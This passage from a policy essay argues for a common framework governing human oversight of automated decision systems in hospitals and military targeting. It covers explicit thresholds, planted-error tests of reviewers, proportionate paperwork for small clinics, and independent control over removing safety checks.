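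A common framework can leave thresholds open without being vague if a named organisation must set them before anyone uses the system. An outsider can check whether a hospital has set a threshold and whether its staff follow it, but can't easily check whether they are "aware" of automation bias. The organisation might still choose a bad threshold, and the framework alone couldn't stop a military command from accepting 60% certainty for strikes. But the command would have to record that it expected up to four in ten of its least certain targets to be wrong, and a court or legislature could ask why it accepted that.

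The other objection is that organisations will complete the paperwork and carry on as before. The Pentagon reportedly had both a rule on revalidating targets and alerts about old intelligence, but neither prevented the Minab strike. Wong and colleagues describe their framework as "design scaffolding" rather than a prescriptive checklist, which avoids some pointless paperwork. But optional guidance would probably have been even easier to ignore than those alerts.

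Organisations can make box-ticking less likely by attaching automatic consequences to results. For example, an expired record is removed from the list, and a team that misses too many planted errors returns to supervised work. Organisations should also choose measures that are hard to game, such as RAIR and RSR reported together. People may still behave better when they suspect a test, which is a reason to compare how they handle planted and real cases.

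The paperwork could also be too much for a small clinic. Under Article 14, oversight should be proportionate to the risk, and a common framework could follow the same principle. A program that schedules appointments wouldn't need most of these checks. Small hospitals using the same sepsis alert could share one evaluator and pool their cases, though each would still need to test the alert on some of its own patients.

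Automatic consequences work only while leaders leave them in place. The Pentagon hired people to reduce civilian harm and later eliminated their jobs, and it could just as easily turn off a block on using expired records. Only someone outside the command that wants to strike should be able to remove such a check, and they should have to record their reason.
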